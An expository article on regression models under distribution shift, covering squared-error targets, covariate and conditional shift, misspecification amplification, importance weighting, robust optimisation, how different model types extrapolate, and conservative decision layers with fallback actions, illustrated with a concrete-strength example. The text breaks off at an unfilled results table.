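# Conservative decision layers for regression models under distribution shift

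## Squared-error regression, distribution shift and the decision layer

A regression model takes a list of measured inputs and predicts a quantity, such as the strength of a concrete mix or the output of a power plant. Its output is a single number, called the point prediction. People usually use this number to make a decision. An engineer decides whether to approve the mix, and a grid operator decides whether to buy reserve power. The decision layer is the rule that turns the prediction and its uncertainty into an action. A conservative decision layer gives up some gain in ordinary cases to avoid heavy losses when the prediction is badly wrong. This trade-off matters most under distribution shift, when the data the model is used on (the deployment data) differ from the data it was trained and calibrated on (the source data).

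### Squared error and the conditional mean

Training a regression model means choosing the function in some class that best fits the source data. The usual measure of fit is squared error, the squared difference between prediction and outcome, averaged over the examples. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, surveyed the 2008 volumes of leading journals and found squared error the most popular score overall. In *Monthly Weather Review*, 58 of the 63 papers that scored forecasts used it.

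The choice fixes what the number means. Write Y for the outcome, x for the input, and μ(x) for the mean outcome among all cases with that input. For any candidate prediction a,

E[(Y − a)² | x] = E[(Y − μ(x))² | x] + (μ(x) − a)²

= Var(Y | x) + (μ(x) − a)².

The cross term drops out because Y − μ(x) averages to zero. The variance does not depend on a, so the total is smallest when a = μ(x). This holds at every x, so the best function under squared error is the conditional mean, or "regression function". The Carnegie Mellon lecture slides *Linear Regression as Prediction* also derive this by conditioning on the input first. A trained model only estimates μ from finite data and a limited class of functions.

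The best forecast depends on the loss. Under absolute error, for instance, it is the median. Gneiting simulated a volatile asset price and scored the same three sets of forecasts under different losses. A statistician who knew the process and always forecast the true conditional mean had the lowest squared error, 5.07, compared with 7.61 for a pessimist who forecast 0.05 every day. The pessimist did slightly better than the statistician on absolute error, 0.96 to 0.97, and an optimist who forecast 5 every day beat them both on relative error.

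### What a held-out score measures

Developers normally check a model by setting aside a random part of the source data and computing the average error there. With enough held-out points, that average is a good estimate of the expected error on fresh data from the same source. This works because the random split leaves the training and test points exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) base their whole study, *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, on this point. Users care about the expected error on the deployment data. If the deployment and source populations differ, the held-out average no longer estimates that error, which can be many times larger than the average.

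A good average error on the test set can also hide large failures at particular sites or in particular years, as Fries, Jung and colleagues (2026) warn in *FLUXtrapolation*. Their data come from 207 towers that measure how much carbon and water passes between the land and the air.

### Three kinds of shift

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes in deployment, but the distribution of outcomes for a given input does not. Lawal and colleagues created this kind of shift from a power plant's records by drawing a source set that favoured cool hours, which left a deployment set that favoured hot ones. Both sets covered the full range of temperatures, and because the sampling depended only on the inputs, the relation between weather and output was the same in both. A model fitted to the source set is trained on many cool hours and few hot ones, but hot hours count heavily in deployment.

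Extrapolation is prediction for inputs in a region with no source data. The same study trained models on simulated buildings with glazing ratios of up to 25% and then used them to predict the heating load at 40%. Even if the relationship between glazing and heating load is stable, two curves can agree everywhere up to 25% and differ above it, and no amount of source data can distinguish them.

Conditional shift is a change in the relation between the inputs and the target. Lawal and colleagues' example is a cheap air-quality sensor that stood beside a certified analyser on an Italian city road. They trained models to convert the sensor's readings into carbon monoxide concentrations using the hours before 1 December 2004, and tested them on the hours after. By then, winter conditions and the ageing of the sensor had changed the concentration that a given reading corresponded to. Checking the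 range of each input would have given little warning of this, because at most 1.6% of the later hours fell outside the earlier range on any single input.

Often the cause is a variable nobody recorded. Suppose the outcome depends on the input x and on some unrecorded condition u. The conditional mean is then an average over u:

μ(x) = Σ E[Y | x, u] · P(u | x), summed over the values of u.

If u becomes more or less common among cases with the same x, μ(x) changes even though the physics has not. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) gives missing variables as the intuitive reason why conditional shift is so common in tabular data. For the tower data, Fries and colleagues name soil and undergrowth as drivers that are missing or only partly observed at global scale.

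Social data have the same problem. *Learning under random distributional shifts* (Bansak, Paulson and Rothenhäusler, 2023) studies models that help to assign refugees and asylum seekers to locations, an approach used in Switzerland, the Netherlands and the United States. The outcomes that matter take years to appear, so the economy has changed by the time a cohort has complete labels. In the paper's model of many small random changes, the error that shift adds to a standard prediction is, to a first approximation, proportional to the outcome variance that the inputs leave unexplained. This fits the missing-variable account, since the more the recorded inputs leave out, the more can drift.

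Real deployments mix these cases, and a large change in the inputs does not imply a large change in the relation between inputs and target. Fries and colleagues compared tests on later years at known sites, on randomly chosen new sites, and on the 40 hottest sites. The difference in inputs grew in that order, but the conditional shift did not. For evapotranspiration, the water lost from plants and soil, the conditional shift was pronounced in the later years and at the hottest sites but smaller at the random new sites.

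### When decisions change the data

Distribution shift can also come from the way a model is used. Suppose a protein engineer measures some sequences, trains a regression model on them as a surrogate for expensive laboratory measurements, and then searches for a new sequence with a high predicted score. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022) call the resulting shift feedback covariate shift in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*. The relationship between sequence and fitness stays fixed, but the training data, including any chance patterns in them, now determine which sequences the model scores next. A search for high predictions will find good proteins, but also sequences whose fitness the model overestimates. In the design run that *Beyond the training set* (2023) examined, the surrogate's error rose sharply as the search went on.

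In some settings, the decision also changes the outcome. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes a bank that charges a higher interest rate to customers with a high predicted risk of default. The higher rate makes default more likely, so the relation the model learned no longer holds. Customers may also adapt their payment habits to the model. Retraining helps only temporarily, because customers then respond to the new model.

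### The density ratio

For covariate shift there is a standard way to express how far the inputs have moved. Let p(x) be the density of inputs in the source data and q(x) their density in deployment. The density ratio, also called the importance weight, is

w(x) = q(x) / p(x).

If hours above 30 °C make up 10% of the source and 30% of deployment, w averages 3 over those hours. In Lawal and colleagues' power-plant case, w is exactly proportional to exp(1.5z), where z is the temperature in standard deviations from its mean. An hour one standard deviation above the mean temperature therefore gets about twenty times the weight of an hour one standard deviation below it.

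The ratio is useful because it converts averages. If L(x) is the expected squared error at input x, then

average of L over deployment = average of w · L over the source.

Labelled source data can thus replace labelled deployment data, which are usually scarce. In practice w is unknown, so Lawal et al. and Fries et al. both estimate it by training a classifier to distinguish source inputs from deployment inputs.

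The identity holds under two conditions. First, L must be the same function in both settings. Conditional shift violates this condition, and no reweighting of the air-quality hours can show what a January reading means. Second, w must be finite at every input that occurs in deployment. Theoretical work commonly assumes an upper bound on w, as *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy, 2024) does. Under extrapolation p(x) is zero, so no bound exists and there are no source points to reweight.

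### Noise, and uncertainty about the function

When the model's prediction f(x) replaces a in the earlier equation, the expected squared error at x is the sum of Var(Y | x) and (μ(x) − f(x))². *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (Fishkov, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2025) calls these the Bayes risk and the excess risk, and derives the same kind of split for several other losses. The variance is noise in the outcome, known as aleatoric uncertainty. Two specimens made from the same recipe and cured for the same time will still break at somewhat different loads, and even a perfect model could not predict which would break first. The second term is the squared error in the model's estimate of the mean. Its size is unknown because μ is unknown, and this uncertainty about the function is called epistemic.

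Whether more data will remove epistemic uncertainty depends on where the data come from, as Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. Textbooks often leave out this condition. The proof's simplest construction has two regions. All the training data lie in the first, where outcomes are fair coin flips, and every outcome in the second equals a hidden bit. No number of extra flips from the first region reduces the uncertainty about this bit, but a single observation from the second region reveals it. If a small share η of the samples comes from the second region, it takes on the order of 1/η samples to learn much about the bit. Models that extrapolate usually have little or no data from the region where they must predict, so a large source dataset is poor grounds for confidence there.

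Some researchers doubt that the labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are adequate. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) shows that different papers use them for different mathematical quantities. It proposes starting from the decision and its loss, and measuring uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available action. This measure is the variance for a point prediction under squared error, but it takes other forms for other decisions and losses.

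### From a prediction to an action

To start from the decision, one lists the possible actions and gives each a payoff for every possible outcome. The best action is the one with the highest expected payoff (decision theorists usually write this as the lowest expected loss). If every payoff is a straight-line function of the outcome Y, the mean μ is all one needs, because the expected value of cY + d is cμ + d. But many practical payoffs have a threshold, with a modest gain on one side and a large loss on the other, so the expected payoff depends on how much probability lies on the losing side. Two predictions with the same mean can put very different amounts of probability there.

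A conservative decision layer also needs a fallback action for when the model is not good enough to act on. Declining to act on the prediction for a given input is called abstention, and the fallback action is a safe default whose result does not depend on the prediction being right. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) describes one such design for controlling an electricity network. A learned controller proposes an action along with a score for its epistemic uncertainty. Once the score reaches a set threshold, control passes to a conventional optimiser that uses a physical model of the network and enforces the network's limits. *TrustMix* (2026) treats when to trust a model and what to use in its place as separate questions. It gradually blends the model's predictive distribution with a fallback distribution, whereas the network controller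 makes a hard switch. The quality of the fallback matters in both designs, and *TrustMix* warns that a poorly chosen one can make predictions worse under large shifts.

In one of Lawal and colleagues' datasets, the source data come from concrete tested at ages of up to 28 days, and the deployment data come from older concrete. In an invented example based on this setting, a model trained on the source data predicts that a new mix will reach a strength of 41 megapascals (MPa) at 90 days, and the design requires 35 MPa. The builder can use the new mix or take the fallback action, which is to pay more for a proven mix.

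| Action | 90-day strength is 35 MPa or more | 90-day strength is below 35 MPa |
|---|---|---|
| Use the new mix | +10 | −50 |
| Use the proven mix | −2 | −2 |

A rule based only on the point prediction would approve the new mix in both of the following cases, because the mean is 41 MPa, well above 35. In the first, the strength is equally likely to be 39 or 43, so the mix is always strong enough and using it is worth +10. In the second, there is a 70% chance of 50 MPa and a 30% chance of 20, so the expected payoff is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 50 = −8, and the proven mix is the better choice.

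The builder does not know which of these pictures is closer to the truth. To decide, the builder must compare the probability that the mix reaches 35 MPa with the probability at which the two mixes would be worth the same. One way to estimate the first probability is with a prediction interval, a range meant to contain the outcome with a stated probability. This is difficult here because the source data contain no specimen older than 28 days.

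## Why low test error may not carry over to deployment

A regression model can pass a held-out test and still do badly under covariate shift, even when the source data cover every input that occurs in deployment. Least squares picks the function in its class with the lowest average squared error over the source inputs. If the class is misspecified, meaning that no function in it equals the conditional mean μ, every candidate is wrong somewhere, and the average error doesn't show where. The error grows if deployment inputs concentrate where the chosen function is wrong.

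### The bound for least squares

Amortila and colleagues work out how large the error can get. They measure the error of a function f by the average of (f(x) − μ(x))², which leaves out the noise in the outcomes, and they assume that outcomes and predictions lie between −1 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the deployment error of the least-squares fit is at most of order

C·ε² + C·log(|F|/δ)/n.

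- n is the number of labelled source examples.
- F is the class of functions under consideration, and |F| is how many it contains. The proof takes this number to be finite.
- δ is the probability that an unlucky sample breaks the bound.
- C is the largest value of the density ratio w(x). No input is more than C times as common in deployment as in the source data.
- ε is the size of the misspecification. Some function in F lies within ε of μ at every input.

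The proof first bounds the fit's error on the source data by 3ε² + 56·log(|F|/δ)/(3n). The deployment error is the average of the same squared errors over the source data, with each multiplied by w(x). Since w(x) is at most C and squared errors are never negative, the deployment error is at most C times the source error.

The term with n comes from sampling. In a small sample, a poor function may fit better than a good one by luck. A larger class offers more chances for this to happen, and more data makes it rarer. C reduces the effective sample size, so with C = 20, 20,000 source examples count as about 1,000. The misspecification term, C·ε², does not depend on n. Even with unlimited data, least squares finds the function in F with the lowest source error, and that function still differs from μ.

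For C = 20, ε = 0.1, a class of 1,000 functions and δ = 0.05, the constants from the proof give a sampling term of 0.037 with 100,000 examples and 0.0037 with a million. The misspecification term is 0.6 in both cases.

### Misspecification amplification

The 0.6 is an upper limit, so the true error could be much lower. To show that the factor C can actually arise, Amortila and colleagues construct an example. Source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and deployment inputs evenly between 0 and 0.05, so C = 20. The outcome is a fair coin flip scored 0 or 1, which makes μ 0.5 everywhere. The class contains only two models, one flat and one lopsided.

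| | Flat model | Lopsided model |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction for inputs up to 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.947 |
| Prediction for inputs above 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Source error | 0.01 | 0.05 × 0.447² = 0.00999 |
| Deployment error | 0.01 | 0.447² = 0.1998 |

In the paper's example, a model class contains one model whose error is 0.01 in both the source and deployment settings. Another model in the class is perfect on 95% of the source inputs and far off on the other 5%. Its source error is slightly lower, so least squares selects it when there is enough data. All the deployment inputs then fall in the region where it is far off, and its error rises to 0.2. The paper's term for this is misspecification amplification.

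A held-out test would not have distinguished the two models. The variance of the coin flips adds 0.25 to every score, so both models would score about 0.26 on held-out source data. In deployment the flat model would still score 0.26, but the lopsided one would score 0.45. Breaking the held-out errors down by region would expose the problem if the developer knew which region to look at.

Averaging the models does not solve the problem. The mixture with the lowest source error gives each model half the weight, and its deployment error is about 0.075, still more than seven times that of the flat model. Minimising the largest error instead of the average error does not work either, because noise in the outcomes can then determine which prediction is chosen. If the outcome is 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, the correct prediction of 0.25 has a largest error of 0.75, while a prediction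 of 0.5 has a largest error of 0.5.

The construction is a worst case. Amortila and colleagues leave open how often real models concentrate their errors like this.

### When the class contains the true function

If F contains μ, then ε = 0 and the misspecification term disappears. The sampling term keeps its factor C, so a shift still slows learning, but with enough data the error goes to zero. The shift does so little harm here because the same function minimises the expected squared error under both the source and deployment distributions, as Kato, Matsui and Inokuchi (2024) explain in *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation*. In the polynomial regressions of *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (2025), which studies how to choose inputs to label, all the methods had similar errors when the class was correct, however far the inputs had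 shifted.

Under misspecification, the best function in the class depends on where the inputs are. Suppose μ(x) = x² and the class contains only straight lines. For inputs spread evenly from 0 to 1, the best line is x − 0.17, which predicts 0.83 at x = 1, where the true value is 1. For inputs spread evenly from 0.8 to 1, the best line is 1.8x − 0.81, which predicts 0.99 there. A richer class would reduce ε, but it would have a larger |F| and so need more data.

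When a richer model class is not an option, the three main remedies in training require different knowledge about deployment. Importance weighting needs a sample of deployment inputs, but not their outcomes. Distributionally robust optimisation needs an assumption about the size or direction of the shift. Disagreement-based regression needs no deployment data or description of the shift, but so far it is mostly theoretical.

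### Importance weighting

Shimodaira proposed in 2000 to multiply each training example's squared error by the density ratio at its input. Training then minimises

(1/n) · Σ w(xᵢ) · (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))².

This weighted source average estimates the average over deployment. In the two-function case, w is 20 for inputs up to 0.05 and zero above, so the weighted fit selects the flat model. But the zero weights discard 95% of the data, leaving only about 50 of 1,000 source examples.

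One way to obtain w is to estimate the two densities separately and divide one by the other, but this magnifies the errors in both. Kato and colleagues instead fit a function s to the ratio directly, by minimising

½ · (source average of s²) − (deployment average of s),

plus a penalty on complicated functions. The deployment average of s equals the source average of w·s. Apart from a constant, the expression is therefore half the source average of (s − w)², which is smallest when s = w. For suitable classes of functions the solution takes only a set of linear equations.

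Mistakes in the estimated ratio still bias the regression, and they can shrink more slowly than ordinary sampling error does. To reduce this bias, Kato and colleagues add a second estimate, a flexible model h of the conditional mean. Their criterion is

source average of w·[(Y − f)² − (h − f)²] + deployment average of (h − f)².

If w is right, the two terms in (h − f)² cancel on average, leaving Shimodaira's criterion. If h is right, the bracket contributes only noise that does not depend on f, and the last term is the deployment error. The method therefore converges to the right answer if either w or h does, but it cannot help if both are wrong.

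Even weighting by the exact ratio can give poor results. In *TILT*, Yamamoto and Wainwright (2026) simulated regressions with 4,096 input variables and 1,024 labelled source examples, using a network too small to represent μ. Weighted and unweighted training performed alike without a shift, but training with the exact ratio deteriorated quickly as the shift grew, because the weights became very uneven.

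Their alternative fits the sum of two functions, f + b, to the labelled source data without computing a density ratio. It adds a penalty of λ times the average of b² over unlabelled deployment inputs, then discards b and deploys f. Where deployment inputs are rare, the penalty on b is small, so b can absorb the misfit. Where they are common, the penalty keeps b close to zero, so f has to fit the data. If p and q are the source and deployment densities and b is flexible enough, this weights each source input by q/(p + λq) instead of the density ratio q/p, and the weight cannot exceed 1/λ. A small λ brings the method close to importance weighting, and a large one brings it close to ordinary least squares.

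TILT was the most stable of the methods in the same simulations, and its advantage grew as the shift got larger. However, every method was tuned on a validation set of 128 labelled deployment examples, which many users would not have. The shifts were also artificial, and Yamamoto and Wainwright ask for tests on natural ones.

### Distributionally robust optimisation

Suppose the developer has no deployment inputs but is willing to assume something about the shift. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) starts from a set U of distributions that deployment might follow, and chooses the function whose worst expected loss over that set is lowest:

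minimise over f the maximum over Q in U of E_Q[(Y − f(X))²].

*Contextures* (2025) describes two common versions. One minimises the loss on the worst fraction α of the data, and the other on the worst of several developer-defined groups. A third takes U to be every distribution within a radius r of the source, usually in Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into another.

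With α = 5%, DRO correctly selects the flat model in the two-function case, because the worst 5% of the flat model's squared errors average 0.36, compared with 0.57 for the lopsided model. This result depends on setting α = 1/C, which requires the developer to know C.

*Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) shows how r affects a bound on the excess deployment loss. For ordinary training, the bound contains L times the distance between the source and deployment distributions, where L limits how fast the loss can change as the data change. DRO replaces that distance with the smaller distance from the deployment distribution to the nearest member of U, but adds a penalty that increases with r. If r is too small, U excludes the deployment distribution, but making r larger than necessary increases the penalty to protect against shifts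 that never occur. Source data alone cannot determine which r to use, and the paper notes that reliable learning is generally impossible if the shift is unrestricted.

Partial knowledge of the shift helps, but the better method depends on what is known. Li and colleagues find that DRO does better when the size of the shift is known but its direction is not. When the direction is known but the size is badly underestimated, robust satisficing can do better. This method sets an acceptable level of loss and limits how fast the loss can rise above it as the data move away from the source distribution.

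Another weakness of DRO is that its worst-case loss includes noise that no model can remove. The worst distribution in U may therefore be the noisiest one, and guarding against it gains nothing. For this reason, Nietert and Kuhn (2026), in *Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression*, judge methods by regret, defined as the error in excess of the best linear model for the deployment distribution. With only a few outcomes to predict, the worst-case regret of DRO is within a constant factor of the best achievable, but with many outcomes it can be worse by a factor that grows with the dimensions of the problem. Directly minimising worst-case regret avoids this, as does penalising the largest singular value of the coefficient matrix. The worst-case regret of ordinary least squares is unbounded in this setting.

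Measured gains from DRO have been small. In a results table from *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression* (2025), DRO lowered the squared loss from 1.088 to 0.973 without any shift, and from 1.290 to 1.217 at the highest shift probability. The improvement fell from about 10% to about 5% as the shift grew, which suggests that part of the benefit is ordinary protection against overfitting. Results on real tabular data are mixed. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) cites evidence that DRO methods are ineffective there, while *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports improvements on a clinical task and a customer-churn task from a version whose set U included both conditional and covariate shift. According to earlier work cited in *Contextures*, DRO and importance weighting both overfit easily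 and usually need early stopping or much stronger regularisation than ordinary training.

### Disagreement-based regression

The lopsided model won in the two-function case because it was slightly better than the flat one over most of the source inputs, and these small gains paid for a large loss elsewhere. Disagreement-based regression, the method that Amortila and colleagues propose, leaves the small differences out of the comparison. It works as follows:

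1. Choose a threshold τ of at least 3ε.
2. For each pair of functions f and g in the class, keep only the source examples where their predictions differ by τ or more.
3. On those examples, add up f's squared errors, subtract g's, and divide by n.
4. Give f the largest such result over all choices of g as its score.
5. Return the function with the lowest score.

In the example, τ = 0.3. The two models differ by only 0.1 for inputs above 0.05, so those examples are excluded. They differ by 0.347 for inputs below 0.05, so those examples are kept. The lopsided model's result against the flat model is 0.05 × (0.2 − 0.01) = 0.0095. The flat model's result is −0.0095 against the lopsided model and zero against itself. Its score is the larger of the two, zero, which is lower than the lopsided model's 0.0095, so the flat model is chosen.

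With a larger class, we don't know which function stays within ε of μ. Taking the maximum over g solves this because that function is always among the comparisons. Subtracting g's errors cancels, on average, the outcome noise, which would otherwise differ between sets of retained examples.

The error of f on the discarded examples cannot be large. If f is within 3ε of the good function at some input, it is within 4ε of μ there, so its squared error is at most 16ε². The rest of the proof adds ε², so the deployment error is at most a misspecification term of 17ε², which no longer contains C, plus a sampling term of the same order as for least squares.

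With ε = 0.1 and C = 20, disagreement-based regression is guaranteed an error of at most 0.17, while the error of least squares can be as high as 0.2. The guarantee is barely better, although disagreement-based regression picks the model with an error of 0.01 here. The gap between the two bounds is much larger when the model class is good and the shift is severe. With ε = 0.01 and C = 1,000, the guarantee is 0.0017, while the error of least squares can be as high as 0.1.

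C must be finite, but the method does not use its value. It does need a threshold suited to ε. If ε is unknown, Amortila and colleagues run the procedure at a series of thresholds, each double the last, and keep the functions whose scores are close to the lowest at each threshold. They then find the smallest threshold for which some function was kept at that threshold and all larger ones, and return that function.

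The main obstacle is computation. The objective is neither smooth nor convex, because examples enter and leave the comparison abruptly as f and g change, and the paper offers no efficient way to minimise it. A developer could compute every comparison for a few hundred trained models on fresh source data. The guarantee would then hold only if one of those models were close to μ everywhere, which is hard to verify.

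### What training cannot repair

The guarantees for covariate shift fail under conditional shift because the relation between input and outcome changes, so even a model that fits the source relation perfectly is wrong for the target. In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) simulate a case in which a hidden variable affects both the input and the outcome, and its average differs between environments. Within each environment the outcome rises with the input, but a line fitted to the pooled data slopes downwards. Group DRO and two other methods designed for distribution shift also produced downward slopes.

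Adding summary statistics of each environment's inputs recovered the upward slope, and adding a measured variable related to the hidden one improved the predictions further. This requires collecting that variable and having source data from more than one environment. A DRO set can include changes in the relation between input and outcome, but the developer must then specify which changes are plausible. In *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) object that designers of robust methods typically rely on such assumptions without checking them against data. Their paper assembles 172 pairs of distributions with natural shifts from eight tabular datasets to allow such checks.

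Weighting can address one kind of conditional shift, called target shift, in which outcomes become more or less common but the distribution of inputs for a given outcome stays fixed. The density ratio then depends on the outcome instead of the input, and *Learning under Target Shift* (2026) develops importance-weighted regression for this case. The air-quality sensor in the previous section does not fit this case, because ageing changed the readings it produced for a given concentration.

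The other limit is regions with no source data, where C is infinite. The bounds for least squares and disagreement-based regression then no longer limit the error, and TILT's criterion, like importance weighting, does not count errors there. Bounds based on the distance between distributions remain finite, but Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the Danger Zone*, point out that this distance does not shrink as source data accumulate, so the bounds are useful only for small shifts. They prove that the error can go to zero outside the source range for holomorphic functions, which are so smooth that their values in one region determine their values beyond it. How far the guarantee extends depends on how smooth the function is.

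The builder's source data stop at 28 days. Without such an assumption about how concrete gains strength, the prediction for 90 days depends on how the chosen type of model extrapolates.

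## What models predict far from their training data

In the concrete example, suppose four types of model were trained on specimens up to 28 days old (the figures here are invented). All four predict that the new mix will have a strength of 36 MPa at 28 days, rising by about 0.08 MPa a day just before then. The source specimens have an average strength of 30 MPa.

| Model | Behaviour beyond 28 days | Prediction at 90 days (MPa) | Prediction at one year (MPa) |
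|---|---|---|---|
| Tree ensemble | Stays at its last value | 36 | 36 |
| Gaussian process | Returns to its prior mean, here the source average | 30 | 30 |
| Plain ReLU network | Continues in a straight line | 41 | 63 |
| tanh network | Levels off | 38 | 38 |

The builder's prediction of 41 MPa comes from the ReLU network, which extrapolates in a straight line. Since the design requires 35 MPa, the builder would reject the mix based on the Gaussian process's prediction and approve it based on any of the other three.

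### Tree ensembles

A regression tree sorts inputs into groups through yes-or-no splits, such as whether a specimen is older than 20 days, and predicts one constant for each group. *Inference Limits of Routine Cement Characterization for CEM I Performance* (2026) describes the two usual ways of combining trees. A random forest averages many trees, each fitted to a random resample of the data. Gradient boosting starts from the average outcome ŷ₀ and adds M trees one at a time, each fitted to the errors that remain:

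ŷ(x) = ŷ₀ + η·T₁(x) + η·T₂(x) + … + η·T_M(x),

where the learning rate η scales each tree's contribution.

A split on age has to fall between two ages in the source data. In every tree, a 90-day specimen therefore lands in the same group as a 28-day specimen made from the same recipe, so the ensemble predicts the same strength for both and misses all the strength gained after day 28. In simulations, *Progression* (2024) trained models on 1,000 samples and tested them well outside the range of those samples. Under every shift, an ordinary random forest did worse than the three other methods, all of which can continue a trend.

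TabPFN has a similar limit, although it is a neural network. Its developers pretrained it on millions of synthetic tables, and it predicts outcomes for new rows of a labelled table without further training. *From Tables to Time* (2025) found that TabPFN's second version keeps predictions within or close to the range of the outcomes it was given. In pretraining, each synthetic table is split at random into labelled rows and rows to predict, so the right answers usually lie inside the labelled range. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) attributes silent failures under shift to the same feature of the pretraining.

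### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. The user chooses a prior mean m(x) and a kernel k(x, x′), which is the covariance between the function's values at two inputs. Most common kernels are large for similar inputs and close to zero for distant ones. *Boundary Variance Inflation Causes Acquisition Bias in Gaussian Processes* (2026) gives the mean and variance after observing the data:

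mean(x) = m(x) + k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ (y − m(X))

variance(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k(x).

The vector k(x) holds the covariances between x and each source input, K holds the covariances among the source inputs, σ² is the noise variance, and y − m(X) is the source outcomes minus the prior mean.

Both corrections contain k(x), so they shrink toward zero when x is far from every source input. The prediction returns to the prior mean and the variance rises to its prior value, as *Sampling from Gaussian Processes* (2025) and *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (2026) explain. With the common kernel exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where d is the distance between inputs, and a length scale ℓ of 10 days, the covariance between day 28 and day 90 is about five billionths of its maximum. A kernel with a linear part would continue a trend instead.

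The rising variance is a useful warning only if the kernel is suitable. For a fixed kernel, the variance depends only on where the source inputs lie, not on the outcomes y, so it stays the same however badly the outcomes disagree with the model.

### Neural networks

Each unit in a neural network takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called a bias, and applies an activation function. The ReLU activation keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. The output of a ReLU network is therefore made of straight pieces, and the outermost pieces continue forever. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with networks trained on y = x² for x between −3 and 3. The slope at the right-hand edge is about 6, so the ReLU network continues roughly along the line 6x − 9. At x = 6 this line gives 27 instead of 36, and at x = 30 it gives 171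 instead of 900.

Every ReLU network is made of finitely many linear pieces, so it eventually becomes linear along any direction from the origin. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) showed in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that this happens close to the training data. They proved that along any such direction, the slope of a very wide two-layer network trained with squared error comes within ε of a constant at a distance of order 1/ε. In experiments with other depths and widths, a straight line explained more than 99% of the variation in predictions beyond the training data.

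If the true function is linear, this behaviour can give the right answer. Xu and colleagues prove that the network recovers a linear function when the training inputs include points in every direction from the origin. In their experiments, the error was much larger when one input variable was constant or always negative in the training data.

A sigmoid or tanh unit levels off for large positive and large negative inputs, so a network built from such units does too. *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (Dakhmouche and Gorji, 2025) proves that when such a network has one input, its prediction approaches a constant exponentially fast beyond either end of the training interval. The trained weights determine the constant and the speed, so the prediction may still change a good deal before it settles. Rocha and colleagues' sigmoid network levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on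 the other, although the outcome at both edges of its training data was 9.

Modern transformers often use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is flat on one side and close to linear on the other. A whole GELU network can still keep growing in both directions, because some of its units flatten in one direction and others in the opposite direction. In Rocha and colleagues' tests, the outputs of 14 of 15 trained networks did so.

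### Why source data cannot choose the continuation

In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) trained a tanh network on one period of a sine wave and tested it on the next. Its average error, relative to the average size of the true values, was 0.3% inside the training range and 155.9% outside. When they gave the same kind of network sin x and cos x as inputs instead of x, the error outside the range fell to 0.3%. The same change reduced TabPFN's error outside the range from 226.2% to 0.1%. With these inputs, the models only have to interpolate, because sin x and cos x take the same values in every later period as in the first.

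Choosing such inputs requires knowledge that the source data may not contain. Suppose two candidate functions differ by a root-mean-square amount ε over the source data. Aguilar and colleagues prove that with n examples and Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, no method can guarantee choosing the right one with probability above

Φ(√n · ε / 2σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This limit also applies to cross-validation and held-out tests. If two strength curves differ by 0.04 MPa up to day 28, the noise is 4 MPa and there are 400 specimens, it is 54%, hardly better than a coin flip.

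A few measurements outside the training range can help more than many inside it. Suppose one curve stays flat after day 28 and the other keeps rising by 0.08 MPa a day. By the corresponding formula for new data, testing ten specimens at ages spread between days 28 and 42 would identify the right curve about 60% of the time, and spreading the ages between days 28 and 90 would raise that to about 87%.

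Adcock and colleagues can prove a guarantee for holomorphic functions because assuming that a function is holomorphic rules out most other curves that fit the same data. The guarantee covers only a limited region around the source data, so it holds for some tanh networks even though their outputs eventually level off.

### Bounding predictions with layer normalisation

Layer normalisation takes the values in one layer of a network, subtracts their average and divides by their standard deviation. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that one such step anywhere in an infinitely wide network keeps its expected prediction within a finite bound for every input.

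After training, such a network's average prediction over random starting weights is the Gaussian-process mean given earlier, with a prior mean of zero, no noise term and a kernel determined by the architecture. In a plain ReLU network, this kernel grows with the size of the input, and for some training sets the predictions grow without limit. Layer normalisation stops the kernel from growing because it divides a layer's values by their standard deviation. Far from the origin, doubling the input roughly doubles both, so the result barely changes.

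The result depends on several assumptions:

- The network is infinitely wide and fully connected. An extension covers other architectures that begin with a linear layer followed by layer normalisation.
- Its activation is ReLU or a close relative. An extension covers almost all popular activations.
- Gradient descent with a small learning rate minimises squared error until convergence.
- The kernel matrix for the training inputs has no zero eigenvalue.

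The training assumption matters because some networks with layer normalisation can fit the training data as well as possible and still give unbounded predictions. The bound applies to the average over random starts, so a single trained network may exceed it. The bound rises with the number of training examples and the size of the largest outcome, and Ziomek and colleagues note that it may be loose. The builder could not use it as a realistic range for concrete strength.

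Tests on ordinary networks gave encouraging results. Ziomek and colleagues trained models on proteins with a small surface area and tested them on proteins with a larger one. They scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average.

| Model | R² on small proteins | R² on large proteins |
|---|---|---|
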